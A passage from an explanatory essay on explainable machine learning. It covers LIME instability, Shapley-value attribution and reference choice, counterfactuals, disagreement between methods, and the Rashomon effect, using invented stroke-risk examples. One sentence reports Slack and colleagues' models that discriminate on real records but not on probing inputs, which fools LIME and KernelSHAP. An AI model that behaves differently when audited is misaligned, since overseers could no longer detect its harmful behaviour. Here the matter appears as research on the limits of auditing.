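These three explanations are incompatible, and only the first matches the black box. There are infinitely many others, because the analyst can split the 10 points between the two factors however she likes. She could even give blood pressure 20 points and diabetes −10, which would make diabetes look protective, and the error would still be zero.

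A complexity penalty may not help. If the surrogate can use only one factor, blood pressure and diabetes are tied. Some versions of LIME use ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the points. This favours the even split, because 5² + 5² is 50, while giving all 10 points to one factor makes 100. The analyst would then get the same wrong answer about the black box every time.

More patients with the same pattern would not help either, but a single made-up patient with high blood pressure and no diabetes would. LIME often makes up such patients because it can change each factor separately, but many of them may be unlike any real patient. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) tested this on breast-cancer records, using average radius and perimeter, which rise and fall almost perfectly together. When a program varied them separately, 66% of the made-up cases were unusual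 compared with the real records, but only 12% were when it preserved their correlation. For two weakly correlated measurements, the figure was about 7% either way.

Made-up records can also contain impossible values. Burger added random amounts to five numbers in census records and found that about 73% of the resulting records had an impossible value, usually a negative capital gain or loss. Preserving the correlations did not reduce this share. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so a random change will often take at least one of the two below zero. LIME's own sampling rarely produced impossible values in a separate test with six census facts that excluded capital gains and losses, so the problem depends heavily on the data.

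The analyst therefore faces a trade-off. If she keeps diabetes and high blood pressure together, as they are in her patients, she can't tell which one the black box uses. Separating them lets her tell, but she may then be fitting the surrogate partly to outputs for patients the hospital will never treat. That is the right choice for finding out how f works. A doctor who wants a summary of how f behaves on the hospital's actual patients might reasonably keep the two conditions together, provided nobody then reads the points as showing which factor f uses.

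### Repeated runs

LIME creates its copies at random, so two runs on the same patient may give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described their method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant copies little weight. Research over the next few years showed this was too optimistic for complicated models.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 100 times on one case, using 1,000 made-up copies each time, to find the five most important measurements. Only three measurements appeared consistently in the top five.

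The results were worse for a neural network that predicted sepsis in intensive-care patients. It used 25 measurements for each of 24 hours, so LIME had 600 inputs to choose from. The researchers ran LIME 20 times on each of two patients' predictions. On average, two runs agreed on the most important input only 37% of the time for one patient and 31% for the other. A doctor who ran LIME twice would probably have got two different main reasons for the same prediction.

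LIME's explanations are sometimes stable. Zhang and colleagues also applied LIME to a random forest that imitated COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants, and it consistently chose the same five factors, including age, race and number of earlier offences.

Drawing more copies usually reduces the variation, but this can be slow because running the black box takes up most of the time needed for an explanation. *BayLIME* (2020), another variant of the method, addresses this problem and points out that running the black box on fewer copies saves time but makes repeated explanations less consistent. Others have avoided random copies by using only the original training records. This makes the results stable, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that the surrogate may then fit badly in regions with few records.

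Zhou, Hooker and Wang's remedy, S-LIME, works out how many copies are enough. Before adding an input to the explanation, the program compares the best candidate with the runner-up. If the gap is so small that a fresh sample might reverse their order, it draws more copies and starts again. With up to 100,000 copies, all 20 runs ranked the same input first for each of the two sepsis patients, though they still differed somewhat on the fifth input for one patient.

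The number of copies needed grows quickly as two factors become closer in importance. Random error in the comparison shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so if the gap between the factors is half as large, the program needs four times as many copies. If the factors are equal, no number of copies is enough to rank them reliably. This is partly why the researchers set an upper limit on the number of copies.

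### A tie that more data cannot break

Two explanations can fit exactly equally well even when the analyst knows every output of the black box. Suppose f uses only two factors, being 65 or over and having high blood pressure. It gives a risk of 2% to patients with neither, 5% to patients with only one, and 20% to patients with both. The analyst weights the four outputs equally and wants an explanation that uses one factor.

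The best surrogate that uses age alone gives 12.5% to patients aged 65 or over and 3.5% to everyone else. Two of its errors are 7.5 points and two are 1.5 points, so the total squared error is 56.25 + 56.25 + 2.25 + 2.25 = 117. The outputs are symmetrical, so the best surrogate that uses blood pressure alone also has an error of 117.

These two surrogates disagree about patients with only one of the factors. For a 70-year-old with normal blood pressure, the age surrogate gives 12.5% and the blood-pressure surrogate gives 3.5%, on opposite sides of the hospital's 10% threshold. The black box gives 5%. Running the black box again would not help, because the analyst already has every output it can produce.

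The analyst can break this tie by allowing a longer explanation. With two factors, the best weighted sum gives each 9 points and reduces the squared error from 117 to 36. This explanation represents the black box more faithfully because it treats both factors alike. But if ten factors were equally important, a faithful explanation would have to include all ten, and people want surrogates because they are short. An analyst who keeps the limit at one factor should at least tell the doctor that another factor would have fit equally well.

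Exact ties are probably rare in real medical data. Near ties are more common, and when they occur, the random sampling may determine which factor the patient hears about.

### Equal fidelity in recent studies

A surrogate's average fidelity score can hide a poor fit for the patient whose prediction needs explaining. In another experiment, Burger fitted surrogates to a neural network around 50 artificial cases. The average squared error was 0.109 close to those cases but 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4% of the test points were close, so the errors there had little effect on the overall score.

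Global surrogates have a similar weakness. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) reports that their fidelity to the black box was up to 13.5 percentage points lower for some groups than the average. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority. Several surrogate decision trees with different structures can also explain the same black box, which the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) counts as a drawback.

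Burger's study also has some of the most direct evidence that equally faithful surrogates can give different reasons. It used a random forest trained on six factors from census records, such as age, occupation and marital status. For each of 250 people, Burger took a sample of similar records and fitted a surrogate to the forest's outputs. Burger then shuffled the values of some or all of the factors across the sample, which kept each factor's values but broke the links between factors, and fitted new surrogates.

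The most important factor changed for 16% to 20% of the people, depending on which columns Burger shuffled. Yet the surrogates predicted the forest's outputs for other, similar people about equally well, with average squared errors between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Some of the changes were sampling noise, since drawing a second sample in the original way changed the most important factor for 8% of the people. These errors are averages over all 250 people, so the surrogates may not have been equally good for each person. Still, a user comparing the averages would have had almost no reason to prefer one sampling method over another.

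Surrogates fitted with LIME's own sampling gave a different top factor for 90% of the people, but their average squared error was also much higher, at 0.017. They therefore don't show that equally faithful explanations disagree.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, found similar freedom with larger surrogates. They used neural networks too complicated to serve as explanations, and made thousands of slightly altered versions of each one. On census data, the least altered versions agreed closely with the original model overall. But for at least 20% of the people in each task, some version gave a different label from the unaltered surrogate. This figure overstates the usual disagreement, because a person was counted even if only one version in thousands gave a different label. No single version gave different labels to more than 10% of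 people.

Even an explanation that is exactly right about one patient may reveal little about how the black box behaves for others. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask which black boxes could have produced a given explanation. They start with all the models a user considers possible, remove those that would have given the patient a different prediction, and then remove those that would have given a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions for a random sample of other patients.

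By this standard, many explanations of complicated models are uninformative. If f could be any smooth function, knowing its exact slope at the man's record doesn't limit what it could predict for such a sample, because f could bend sharply just beyond that record. The slope becomes informative if the user also knows that f can't rise or bend too steeply. Günther and colleagues therefore suggest giving people information about the model's stability along with the explanation. A doctor who knew how much the stroke model's output could change between similar patients would have better grounds for applying one patient's explanation to another.

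## How attribution methods divide the credit differently

The points in a LIME surrogate are one way to divide a prediction among its inputs. An analyst can also calculate a feature attribution directly from the black box's outputs, without fitting a simpler model. She still has to decide how to split the credit among factors that work together, and whom to compare the patient with.

### Sharing out 18 points

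The invented 70-year-old in the running table has a 20% risk. His risk would be 2% if he were under 65 with normal blood pressure, so his age and blood pressure together add 18 percentage points. The analyst wants to know how many of those points to attribute to each.

She can start with the 2% version and restore his real values one at a time. If she restores his age first, the output rises from 2% to 6%, and restoring his blood pressure then takes it to 20%, so age gets 4 points of credit and blood pressure gets 14. If she restores his blood pressure first, the output rises only to 4%, and restoring his age then takes it to 20%, so age gets 16 points and blood pressure gets 2.

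Neither order is better justified than the other. The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same problem in 1953, when he worked out how the players in a game might share what they win by cooperating. He averaged each player's contribution over every possible order. Averaging over the two orders here gives age 10 points, halfway between 4 and 16, and blood pressure 8, halfway between 14 and 2.

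With more factors the formula is longer. Write n for the number of factors and v(S) for the output when only the factors in a set S have the patient's own values. To get the Shapley value of factor i, the analyst calculates the following for every set S that leaves i out, and adds up the results:

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The term in brackets is the amount i adds when it joins the factors in S. The fraction before it is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before i, which is always one half when there are two factors in total. The ten inputs in Zhou and colleagues' stroke model can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but the formula uses only 1,024 values of v, one for each set of inputs.

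Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, in 2017. One version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values by fitting a weighted sum to altered records, much as LIME does, but it weights the records differently. Another, TreeSHAP, calculates them exactly and quickly for models made of decision trees.

Occlusion, which removes one factor at a time from the man as he is, gives age 16 points and blood pressure 14. These add up to 30, although there are only 18 points to share. Of those 18, age adds 4 by itself, blood pressure adds 2 by itself, and the other 12 appear only when he is older and also has high blood pressure. Removing either factor loses all 12, so occlusion counts them twice.

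| Method | Points for age | Points for blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore age first | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Restore blood pressure first | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Shapley value | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Remove one factor at a time | 16 | 14 | 30 |

### What the axioms settle

Supporters of Shapley values often point out that they are the only division that obeys four rules, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the numbers add up to the whole difference between the patient's output and the starting output.
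- Symmetry: two factors that always add the same amount get the same number.
- Dummy: a factor that never changes the output gets zero.
- Additivity: if the output is the sum of two parts, a factor's number is the sum of its numbers for the parts.

The man's 18 points show why the rules allow only one division of the credit. Age alone adds 4 points, blood pressure alone adds 2, and the combination adds another 12. The dummy and efficiency rules require the 4 to go to age and the 2 to blood pressure. Symmetry and efficiency require the two factors to split the 12 equally. Additivity then gives 4 + 6 = 10 for age and 2 + 6 = 8 for blood pressure.

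These rules are appealing for sharing prize money, but it is less obvious that an explanation should obey them. Efficiency is still useful in practice, because it helps readers check that nothing is missing. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, notes that this is hard to check with LIME, whose numbers do not add up to the difference from a baseline.

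Doctors can also misread numbers that add up. The output would fall by 14 points if the man's blood pressure were normal, but a doctor who sees 8 points for blood pressure may assume that it would fall by only 8.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, lists this misreading among several found in published papers. It also describes a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues showing that no attribution method can satisfy linearity, efficiency and a criterion of faithfulness to the model together. An analyst therefore has to choose which to give up.

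### The reference patient

The axioms take the outputs v(S) as given, but the analyst has to decide what it means for a factor to be absent. The black box can't run without a value for the man's age, so the analyst substitutes the age of another person, called the reference.

So far the reference has been a younger man with normal blood pressure. Suppose it is instead an older man with normal blood pressure, for whom the black box gives 6%. Both he and the patient are over 65, so age gets 0 points and blood pressure gets all 14. If the reference is a younger man with high blood pressure, age gets 16 points and blood pressure gets 0. All three splits are Shapley values and satisfy every axiom.

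In each comparison, smoking and diabetes get zero credit because the reference patient also smokes and has diabetes. A reader who saw those zeros without knowing the reference might wrongly conclude that the black box does not use smoking.

Analysts who use SHAP usually average over many reference patients, but then the mix of patients matters. Take two invented groups made up of the four versions of the man in the running table:

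| Reference group | Points for age | Points for blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions equally common | 6.5 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 50% older with high blood pressure, 30% older with normal, 10% younger with high, 10% younger with normal | 2.6 | 5.0 | 7.6 |

Age gets the most credit with the first reference group, but blood pressure gets the most with the second. A hospital could get the second result for the same patient and model by drawing its reference patients from a clinic for older people.

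The analyst also chooses which output to explain. If she explains the label "high" instead of the percentage, age and blood pressure each get half the credit, because the label changes only when both are present.

Sarpong and Commey find it acceptable for an explanation to depend on the reference, since different references suit different questions. They object when researchers leave the reference unstated or present their result as the only correct one. The choice of reference can have a large effect. They cite work on integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes on the way from the reference to the patient, in which replacing a reference of zeros with an average one could change the sign of the credit given to most features.

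### Factors that rise and fall together

Even with a fixed group of reference patients, attribution methods can fill in a missing factor in two ways. The previous section described a black box that starts everyone at a 5% risk, adds 10 percentage points for high blood pressure and ignores diabetes, in a sample where every patient has both conditions or neither. Suppose half the patients have both. The average output is then 10%, and a patient with both gets 15%, so the methods have 5 points to divide between the two conditions.

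- In the marginal version, the analyst draws the missing value from all the reference patients. If she knows only that the patient has diabetes, she draws his blood pressure from everyone, and the average output stays at 10%. Diabetes gets 0 points and blood pressure gets 5.
- In the conditional version, she draws it only from patients who share the facts she already has. Everyone with diabetes also has high blood pressure, so knowing about the diabetes raises the average output to 15%. Knowing about the blood pressure does the same. Whichever fact comes first gets all 5 points, and the average is 2.5 each.

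The conditional version gives half the credit to a factor that the black box ignores. The dummy axiom does not prevent this, because it applies to v, not to the black box. In the conditional version, learning that a patient has diabetes changes v.

The marginal answer is the right one here for someone who wants to know which inputs the black box uses. But like LIME with its made-up copies, it relies on outputs for people unlike any in the sample. Sarpong and Commey describe how Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated when given real people's records but not when given unrealistic ones. LIME and KernelSHAP then gave explanations that looked harmless.

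The conditional version stays close to real patients, but the analyst has to estimate how all the factors vary together, which is difficult with many inputs. Sarpong and Commey recommend using the marginal version by default for tree models, and also discussing the conditional version when the link between factors is built in, such as when one column is calculated from another. They call a Shapley value "underdetermined" if the researcher does not say which version it is.

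How the analyst records the inputs can also change the explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines the effect of grouping numerical inputs into bands, such as "65 or over" instead of an exact age. With three bands, the typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5% of its total, enough to reorder the factors in the middle of the ranking but not those at the top.

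### The smallest change that alters the verdict

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the patient's record, usually the smallest one, that would alter the black box's prediction, and so it doesn't divide the credit. For the man, either normal blood pressure or being under 65 would be enough.

Each of these changes alters one fact, so they tie if "smallest" means the fewest facts changed. If it means the shortest distance, the analyst must decide how many years of age equal a given drop in blood pressure, which is the same problem as defining a neighbourhood in LIME.

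With measured quantities there are usually many more answers. Suppose the label would change if a patient's systolic pressure fell by 20 mmHg or his weight fell by 10 kilograms, and that each kilogram lost has the same effect on the black box's output as a 2 mmHg fall in pressure. Then a fall of 10 mmHg and 5 kilograms would also change the label, and so would every other combination with the same total effect.

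These explanations are all true at once, whereas at most one of the 31 rules for the man's label could be the complete rule. Anyone with access to the black box can confirm each explanation with a single run. Having several isn't a sign that any is wrong, so a doctor can reasonably pick the one that the patient can act on. But a patient who hears about one change may assume it is the only one. Nobody has yet run the black box on a version of the man who doesn't smoke, and that change might be enough too.

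Counterfactuals also depend on the hospital's threshold. If it were 5%, normal blood pressure would no longer be enough, and the only single change in the table that would still work is being younger. He would lose the only explanation he could act on, even though the black box had not changed.

Explanations also need careful wording. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), clinicians reviewed statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". This describes a change in the model's output, but it sounds like a prediction about the patient's health.

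### Conflicting answers or different questions?

So far, age has received 0, 4, 10 and 16 points, all calculated from the same four outputs. Researchers disagree about whether such results conflict.

Sarpong and Commey think that methods that calculate different quantities should give different numbers, and that asking which method is correct often amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

In a large diabetes study, *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026), SHAP ranked high blood pressure first of 12 factors, while permutation importance ranked it last. Permutation importance shuffles one factor among the patients and measures how much less accurate the model becomes. Kishore and Navaneethan suggest that high blood pressure matters mainly in combination with high cholesterol, which SHAP takes into account.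 Shuffling it barely reduces accuracy because related factors carry much of the same information. Permutation importance also depends on the patients' actual outcomes, whereas a SHAP value depends only on the model's outputs.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*, instead infer from the inconsistency between popular methods that at least some of the explanations must be incorrect. Many users would probably agree, because nobody has told them that "Why is this patient at high risk?" is several different questions.

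Sarpong and Commey have the better case on whether the explanations can be true together. Two explanations are incompatible if they imply different outputs or different internal calculations, but all the numbers for the man follow from the same four outputs. So the third premise of the argument against surrogates, that the different reasons can't all be right, is false for attributions that state their method and reference.

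That is little help to someone who receives only the list "age 10, blood pressure 8". A second black box could start at the same 2% and always add 10 points for age and 8 for blood pressure. It would also give the man 20%, with the same Shapley values. But if his blood pressure were normal, the second black box would give him 12% and still label him high-risk, while the original would give him 6%. The attribution is correct for both models, so the doctor can't use it to work out which one she has.

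Some disagreements come from mistakes or sampling noise. Sarpong and Commey propose first checking that two methods explain the same output and use the same inputs, then comparing their references and their treatment of absent factors, and finally estimating the error in each. They would say the methods disagree in substance only if all of this matches.

Methods that answer different questions may also differ in quality. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns explanations back into predictions and scores how well they reproduce the black box's outputs. Of four methods, SHAP scored highest and LIME lowest, 0.26 apart on a scale where 1 is perfect. This test may favour methods whose numbers are meant to add up to the output, so it does not show which method is best for other purposes.

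### Different methods on the same model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) introduced the name "disagreement problem" in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable. They were more concerned when the methods named different top factors, put them in a different order, or disagreed about whether a factor raised or lowered the prediction.

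Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets, none of them medical. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom the COMPAS program had assessed. The researchers used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For a neural network trained on these records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants.

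A good part of this disagreement seems to come from how the methods define credit. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both measure how steeply the output changes, agreed closely. Integrated gradients also agreed closely with a method that multiplies each gradient by its input's value. But both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. Han and colleagues found the same split when they explained a linear regression.

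Agreement between methods also varied with the type of data. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. The researchers also asked practitioners how they would settle disagreements. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know.

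One proposed remedy is to train models so that explanation methods agree more often. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can adjust during training. This might make a model easier to explain, but agreement doesn't prove that the explanations are accurate. Two methods can agree because they use the same reference and miss the same things.

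In medical studies, SHAP and LIME sometimes agree closely and sometimes very little. *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis* reports that both methods ranked the same three factors highest: the heart's pumping capacity, diabetes and age. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, the two methods shared between one and four of their top five factors, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average was 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression.

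Model complexity can't fully explain why attribution methods disagree. Krishna and colleagues suggested that complexity makes methods disagree, because they found at least as much disagreement for neural networks as for logistic regression. But in the hepatitis study, the methods agreed least on the simplest model.

In the diabetes study, the rank correlation was −0.46 between SHAP and permutation importance, 0.24 between SHAP and LIME, and 0.15 between permutation importance and LIME. With only 12 factors, none of these correlations differs reliably from zero. Another passage in the paper gives the highest correlation as 0.11 rather than 0.24, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

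Attribution methods often identify many of the same important factors but rank them differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten factors, but the factor LIME ranked first was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. A patient who is told only the main reason for a prediction could easily hear a different reason depending on which method was used.

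*Multiple Explainable Approaches to Predict the Risk of Stroke Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies five methods to models trained on a public dataset of 5,110 patients, 249 of whom had a stroke. For one of the models, SHAP ranked age first, average blood glucose second and living in a rural area fifth. ELI5, a software library that ranks factors, put body mass index and living in a rural area at the top.

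A third method, QLattice, produced a formula that used only age and glucose. QLattice searches for its own model, so the formula does not strictly explain the same one. The paper does not measure agreement between the methods. It concludes that age, body mass index, glucose, high blood pressure and heart disease matter most, but this list does not show how differently the methods ranked them.

### Separating the method from the model

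Many clinical studies change the model and the explanation method at the same time, so readers can't tell which one made the explanations differ. A study by Brankovic and colleagues lets readers separate the two effects. They used records from Australian hospitals to predict which adults on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours and which children would return to hospital within 30 days. For each task, they trained a neural network and an XGBoost model and applied SHAP to both. They also explained the network with deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the output back through the network layer by layer to divide it among the inputs.

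The same group, Brankovic, Huang and colleagues, had published a shorter comparison, *Elucidating Discrepancy in Explanations of Predictive Models Developed Using EMR*. In that comparison, SHAP and deep Taylor decomposition apparently explained different models. The table shows how many of the top five factors two explanations shared, over all patients.

| What differed | Deterioration | Readmission |
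|---|---|---|
| Only the method (SHAP or deep Taylor decomposition, on one network) | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only the model (SHAP on the network or on XGBoost) | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Both | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changing both reduced agreement far more than changing either one alone. The last row comes from a different type of network and, for readmission, from earlier records, so the comparison is imperfect. But it suggests that studies that change both at once will overstate how much the methods themselves disagree.

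Lists for a whole hospital can also hide disagreement about individual patients. Among the deteriorations that the models predicted correctly, the explanations agreed on the top factor 84% of the time, on the top two 20%, and on the top three less than 3%. For readmission, they agreed on the top factor in 55% of cases and on the top two in less than 1%. These figures seem to reflect differences between both methods and models.

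They may also overstate how much the disagreement matters to a doctor. Vital signs are closely linked, and Brankovic and colleagues point out that different groups of them can indicate the same kind of deterioration. If one explanation names oxygen saturation and another names the flow of oxygen the patient is receiving, both direct attention to his breathing.

The deterioration data allowed an unusual check of the attributions because the hospital's system recorded which measurement set off each alert. The top factor matched the recorded trigger in 48% of cases for SHAP on XGBoost, 69% for SHAP on the network and 73% for deep Taylor decomposition on the network. When the researchers left out cases where the top factor was administrative, such as length of stay, the match rate rose to 75–80% for all three.

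A mismatch here does not prove that an explanation is wrong about the model. XGBoost may have relied on how long patients had been in hospital, in which case SHAP was right to report it. The check measures whether an explanation points to what is about to go wrong with the patient, which matters more to a doctor than whether it is faithful to the model. The group's 2023 paper described the explanations as potentially reliable when the top factor was a vital sign. In *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) reached a harsher conclusion, that the explanations were not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they might still offer useful insights.

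Zihni, Madai and colleagues (2020), in *Opening the black box of artificial intelligence for clinical decision support*, compared explanations of five models that predicted patients' disability three months after a stroke. The models used seven facts about each of 314 Berlin patients and were about equally accurate, with C-statistics between 0.81 and 0.83. The researchers explained three forms of logistic regression by the models' own coefficients, a tree-based model with SHAP, and a neural network with deep Taylor decomposition.

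Age and stroke severity were the two most important factors in every model except plain logistic regression, which still ranked both highly. The other factors varied more. The neural network gave diabetes about as much importance as age, which the researchers had not expected. The logistic regressions gave a patient's sex high importance, while the tree-based model and the network did not. Zihni and colleagues had checked that the inputs were only weakly related, so correlation is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences. But each kind of model had its own explanation method, so the study can't show whether the models relied on different factors or the methods measured importance differently.

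A much larger comparison used SHAP throughout and varied the model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, most of them not medical, and examined cases where all five gave the same label. In 35% of the 93,510 comparisons, two models' SHAP rankings had a correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. On the COMPAS records, SHAP ranked earlier convictions as the main factor in a high-risk label from XGBoost, but age as the main factor in one from logistic regression.

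These models agreed less than it may seem, because two models can give a patient the same label but different risks. With a threshold of 10%, two stroke models that gave a patient risks of 11% and 60% would count as agreeing. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for logistic regression, so part of the gap may come from the method. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison with LIME on five datasets, the gap between the two averages shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. How much two models appear to differ therefore depends on the method used to explain them. *Position* (2026) similarly treats stability as a property of the model and the method together.

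A language model can also list the factors behind its own prediction. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (2026) compares such lists with SHAP's rankings for an XGBoost model on 300 clinical cases. On a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones, the difference was 1.54 when the language model had no examples. But the language model was right in only 49% of cases, against 82% for XGBoost, so there was little reason to expect the same factors. With worked examples and SHAP information in its instructions, the difference fell to 0.38 and its accuracy rose to 75%. Part of that agreement may be copying, because the language model had already seen information from the SHAP explanation used in the comparison.

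## Many explanations of one model, many models, and the causes of stroke

Two explanations of a stroke prediction may name different factors because they describe one model in different ways, or because they describe different models. People also tend to read an explanation of a model as an explanation of what causes strokes. It helps to separate differences between explanations of one model, differences between models, and the causes of stroke, because each requires a different kind of evidence.

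### Four claims that are easy to confuse

| Claim | Invented stroke example | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Several surrogates fit one black box | One surrogate attributes a "high" label to smoking, another to diabetes | More outputs from the same black box |
| Several models predict stroke equally well | Two hospitals' models are equally accurate, but only one uses blood pressure | The outcomes of more patients, especially those on whom the models disagree |
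| Different calculations give the same outputs | Two programs reach the same risk for every patient by different steps | The programs' code or internal values |
| Several causal accounts fit the same patient data | High blood pressure causes strokes, or something else causes both | Trials, or other studies designed to detect causes |

The 31 rules for the invented 70-year-old illustrate the claim about surrogates. Running the black box on altered copies of his record rules some of them out, but it cannot show whether a different model predicts strokes better. That requires comparing both models' predictions with what happens to patients.

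Comparing outputs can't distinguish two programs that always agree. The four outputs in the running table fit the formula 2 + 4 × age + 2 × blood pressure + 12 × age × blood pressure, where age is 1 for a patient of 65 or over and blood pressure is 1 if it is high. One program could calculate this formula, while another could store the four percentages and look up the right one. Both would give the man the same answer to any question about changes to his record, so he has little reason to care which one the hospital uses. The hospital's engineers do have a reason to care, because raising the 4 points for age to 6 changes two outputs, whereas editing a stored percentage changes only one. The difference can also affect some explanations, such as Deep Taylor decomposition, which works back through a network's layers and so can divide the credit differently in two networks with identical outputs.

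For the causal claim, suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients have high blood pressure, and that 80 of them have a stroke, compared with 30 of the other 600. High blood pressure may be causing the extra strokes. But perhaps all 400 patients have stiff arteries, which cause both the high blood pressure and the extra strokes. Both accounts fit the stroke rates of 20% and 5% exactly. Bringing blood pressure down to normal should cut the 80 strokes to about 20 if high blood pressure is the cause, but should make no difference if stiff arteries are. A trial that lowered blood pressure in a randomly chosen half of the patients would show which account is right.

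Doctors know that lowering blood pressure with drugs prevents strokes. But this doesn't show that a particular black-box model uses blood pressure, and a perfect description of the model wouldn't show that the drugs work.

### The Rashomon effect

Leo Breiman, the statistician who developed random forests, called the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect (Breiman, 2001). The name comes from a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories.

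Breiman's simplest example is a regression that may use only five of 30 available factors. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Analysts usually pick the equation with the lowest error, but many others generally come within 1% of that error. Breiman wrote out three such equations, and each gives a different picture of which factors matter. In his own experiments, he could remove a random 2–3% of the data and get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error on test cases. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

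Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the set of good models precisely. With S as the measure of error, x as a patient's record and y as the patient's outcome, the Rashomon set is:

R(ε) = { f in F : average of S(f(x), y) ≤ average of S(f_ref(x), y) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, such as all decision trees with up to five questions. The reference model, f_ref, could be the one a hospital already uses, and ε is how much extra error the analyst will accept. A larger ε or a broader F lets more models into the set. The set therefore depends on the analyst's choices, as a surrogate's fidelity does, but the models' error is measured against patients' real outcomes.

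Fisher and colleagues then ask how much the models in the set can differ in their use of one factor. They measure this with reliance, a form of permutation importance that divides the model's error after shuffling a factor by its error before. A reliance of 1 means shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means it doubles the error. The lowest and highest reliance on blood pressure in the Rashomon set give the range of importance it can have in a good model.

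In an invented example, 50 of 100 patients have both high blood pressure and diabetes, and the other 50 have neither. Strokes occur in 40 of the patients with both conditions and 10 of those with neither.

| Predict a stroke if the patient has... | Error | Expected error after shuffling blood pressure | Reliance on blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| high blood pressure | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| diabetes | 20% | 20% | 1 |
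| both | 20% | 35% | 1.75 |

If these are the only good models, the range is 1 to 2.5. Someone who saw only the diabetes rule might conclude that blood pressure is useless for predicting strokes, or think it essential after seeing only the blood-pressure rule. Fisher and colleagues also propose a stricter measure that shuffles a factor only among patients who match on everything else. Here this shuffling would change nobody's blood pressure, so all three rules would score 1. For these patients, blood pressure adds no information beyond diabetes, even though a model may depend on it heavily.

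The range of reliance on a factor can support a firm conclusion even when the models disagree. Fisher and colleagues used the records of 3,373 Florida defendants to study COMPAS, whose workings are secret. Their models predicted the program's scores, not the defendants' later crimes, so they were surrogates for COMPAS. Among models with at most about 10% more error than the reference model, reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00, meaning no reliance, to 1.56. Reliance on age, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Every good model of this kind therefore relied on the second group of factors, while some did not rely on race or sex. The conclusion extends to COMPAS itself only if at least one of the good models relies on these factors as much as COMPAS does. The 95% confidence intervals for the two ranges also overlap slightly, so the gap between them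 is uncertain.

Importance ranges calculated from a single dataset can also be unstable. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023) therefore resample the data many times, find the good models for each resample, and report the distribution of a factor's importance across all of them.

The disagreement about diabetes and sex among Zihni and colleagues' five stroke models may be another example of the Rashomon effect, although the explanation methods also differed.

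### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks hospitals and courts should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the black box. Babic and Cohen argue much the same. If a surrogate is wrong in one case in ten, a person who receives an explanation doesn't know whether theirs is wrong.

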